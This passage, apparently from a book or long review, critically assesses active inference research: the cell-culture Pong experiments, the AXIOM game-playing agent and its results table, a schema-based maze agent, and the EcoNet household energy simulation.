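These controls show that living neurons do better than chance when they receive information about the ball, but they don't show that the neurons do so by avoiding unpredictability. Besides being unpredictable, the stimulation after a miss lasts forty times as long as the burst after a hit. If long, scattered stimulation disrupted a culture's connections and a short burst left them intact, the culture would tend to lose patterns of activity that miss the ball and keep those that hit it, even without a generative model.

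Kagan and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment with silence in place of the feedback, or with no feedback at all, and concluded that structured feedback is important for learning. But silence changes the amount of stimulation as well as its predictability. A cleaner test would deliver stimulation of the same length, rate and voltage after every miss, and vary only whether the pattern repeats. If Kagan and colleagues are right, cultures should improve more when the pattern does not repeat.

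Their hypothesis is also less exact than that of Isomura and colleagues. It gives the direction in which play should change but not the amount, because it does not specify the culture's generative model.

The word "sentience" in the title is stronger than the experiment can support. Kagan and colleagues define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A computer program that learns from a camera would meet this definition. Most readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, and longer rallies don't measure that. The abstract's phrase "apparent learning" fits the results better.

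### AXIOM and ten short games

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing agent of the same name, developed by researchers at the AI company VERSES and their collaborators. The agent is built on the assumption that the world consists of objects that mostly move smoothly and occasionally interact. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts them into types. A third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing. The fourth predicts the next motion and reward from what is nearby.

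The agent learns one frame at a time by lowering F, using independence assumptions like those in the section on networks of beliefs. It uses no neural network. When no existing component of the model explains an observation well, AXIOM adds a new one. Every 500 frames it tries merging components, and it keeps a merger if the model's fit to the data, after a penalty for complexity, does not get worse.

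To plan, AXIOM simulates sequences of up to 32 actions. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted reward to 0.1 times the expected information gain. This score is a version of expected free energy. The games supply the rewards, so the designers didn't have to write the preferences by hand, but they did choose the weight of 0.1.

They also created the ten test games, which use plain coloured shapes and include versions of Pong and Breakout. An agent gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. The comparison is with two deep reinforcement learning systems. BBF learns the value of actions without a model of the world, while DreamerV3 learns a neural-network model and plans with it. The table shows total reward after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, with column totals in the last row.

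| Game | AXIOM | Without information gain | Without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
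| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −96 | −55 |
| Sum | 712 | 849 | 371 | 15 | 21 |

The AXIOM agent's average scores match or beat those of BBF and DreamerV3 in eight of the ten games. In the other two, Cross and Drive, it scores below both, although the text of *AXIOM* claims that it matches or beats them in every game. The agent has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. A run takes about half an hour for AXIOM and BBF, and two and a half hours for DreamerV3.

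AXIOM's advantage is partly that it learns faster. In Hunt, BBF given 100,000 steps reaches the level that AXIOM reaches in 10,000, while DreamerV3 makes no measurable progress. In Gold, both BBF and DreamerV3 improve but stay below AXIOM.

Removing the information-seeking term raises the average score in eight of the ten games, though several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the agent without the term scores higher because it stops trying to cross after a few collisions and so avoids further penalties. The agent with the term keeps returning to collisions because they are informative at first. Information gain helps in Bounce. The researchers expect it to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find, which is plausible, but these ten games do not test it.

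Removing the mergers nearly halves the total and cuts the scores in Gold and Hunt by about three quarters. Merging lets the agent generalise from single events. For example, after losing points when the ball reaches a few places along the bottom of the screen, it can infer that the whole bottom edge is dangerous.

AXIOM's lead over the two deep learning systems does not depend on the term that separates expected free energy from expected reward. Without that term, AXIOM plans for reward alone, as many reinforcement learning agents do, and it still easily beats both systems on total score. The lead must come from the model of objects, the way AXIOM learns it, or both. Free energy has a role in the learning and in deciding which components to merge. But neither deep learning system starts with a model of objects, so the comparison can't show whether the lead comes from the free energy objective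 or the model's structure. Separating the two would require comparing AXIOM with a system that has the same model of objects but a different learning rule.

In another variant, the designers specified how close objects must be to interact and tuned this distance for each game. AXIOM's total rose to 935, which suggests that structure matters a great deal. The designers acknowledge that people supplied the agent's core assumptions about objects.

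### Reusing the order of a task

Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, use the same general method with a different structure. They simulate a task from a rodent experiment. A maze has nine wells, and a reward appears at four of them in a fixed order, A, B, C, D and then A again. The four wells change between blocks of trials, but the cycle stays the same. Experienced animals in a new block head quickly for A once they have found D. An animal choosing at random among the other eight wells would go to A one time in eight.

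The agent's lower level navigates the maze, and its upper level keeps track of the position in the cycle. A separate mapping links each stage of the cycle to a well. In a new block, the agent can keep the cycle, which Van de Maele and colleagues call a schema, and has to learn only the mapping. The main comparison agent has no reusable schema, so it learns a separate cycle for each set of wells. Another comparison agent picks its goals at random. All the agents use the same lower level to navigate.

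The agents with a schema outperform the others, even when the others are trained on more data. The main agent they are compared with also uses active inference, so the gain comes from separating the order of the goals from their locations. A reinforcement learning agent with the same separation might improve just as much.

In a harder version of the task, the agent must visit the wells in the order A, B, C, B, so at B it must remember whether it came from A or C. Van de Maele and colleagues solve this with another change of structure, giving the upper level two distinct states for B.

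The upper level selects the next goal, and the lower level then prefers places less the further they are from that goal. The designers specify this rule for turning a goal into preferences, but not which wells to prefer.

Van de Maele and colleagues also compare the agent's internal variables with recordings from the rodents' medial frontal cortex. Some cells there track progress towards a goal wherever it is, and others respond to a combination of goal and place. The model contains similar variables, though the match is qualitative. Any model that represented the stage of the task separately from the location would probably contain them too, so the recordings are better evidence for that structure than for free energy minimisation.

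### Heating a room and charging a battery

Preferences are the difficult part of household energy management, because people want warm rooms, low bills and low emissions at once. In *EcoNet*, Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues (2025) simulate a one-room house with two active inference agents. One sets the thermostat to heat, cool or off, and the other charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it alone. The agents decide in two-hour steps, using synthetic data on weather, prices, occupancy and solar power.

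The designers set the preferences by hand. The thermostat agent prefers a comfortable temperature, which depends on the electricity price and whether it expects anyone in the room. The battery agent prefers low costs and emissions. Their goals can conflict, and as with the two anglers, agents that each minimise their own score may not reach the best joint result.

Boik and colleagues score plans by expected free energy, so the thermostat agent could sometimes let the room get cold for the same reason the fish chose to go hungry.

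Boik and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, not as a controller for real buildings. They cite a review showing that established methods have already cut costs in field trials. The review covers reinforcement learning and model predictive control (which plans ahead with a model and keeps revising the plan). Average cost savings were 16% in 24 trials in homes and 13% in 80 trials in commercial buildings.

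Boik and colleagues also describe an earlier active inference system for buildings, which brought indoor temperatures closer to the desired ones than reinforcement learning did. They find this unsurprising, because the active inference model already contained knowledge of the heating system. As with AXIOM, this built-in knowledge could explain the result without any advantage from minimising free energy.

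One argument for active inference is that it derives the balance between exploring and pursuing goals from first principles. In the simplest form of expected free energy, one nat of information is worth one nat of log preference. AXIOM instead gives information a weight of 0.1, and its total score was higher still with a weight of zero. In practice, the right balance depends on the task.

### Larger problems and outside tests

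Friston is an author of the two cell-culture studies, from 2022 and 2023, and of *EcoNet*, and researchers at VERSES wrote or co-wrote all three papers on artificial agents. These ties make replication by other groups more valuable, especially for AXIOM, whose developers also designed the games and configured the rival systems.

AXIOM has not yet been applied to complicated control tasks. The AXIOM paper lists Atari games and Minecraft as targets for future work. The model's assumptions would be harder to satisfy there, because the games used so far have simple shapes that are easy to separate into objects.

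Robots are harder still. De Vries believes that a team of toddlers would probably beat the current champions of humanoid robot football. He describes how a team of active inference robots might play instead.
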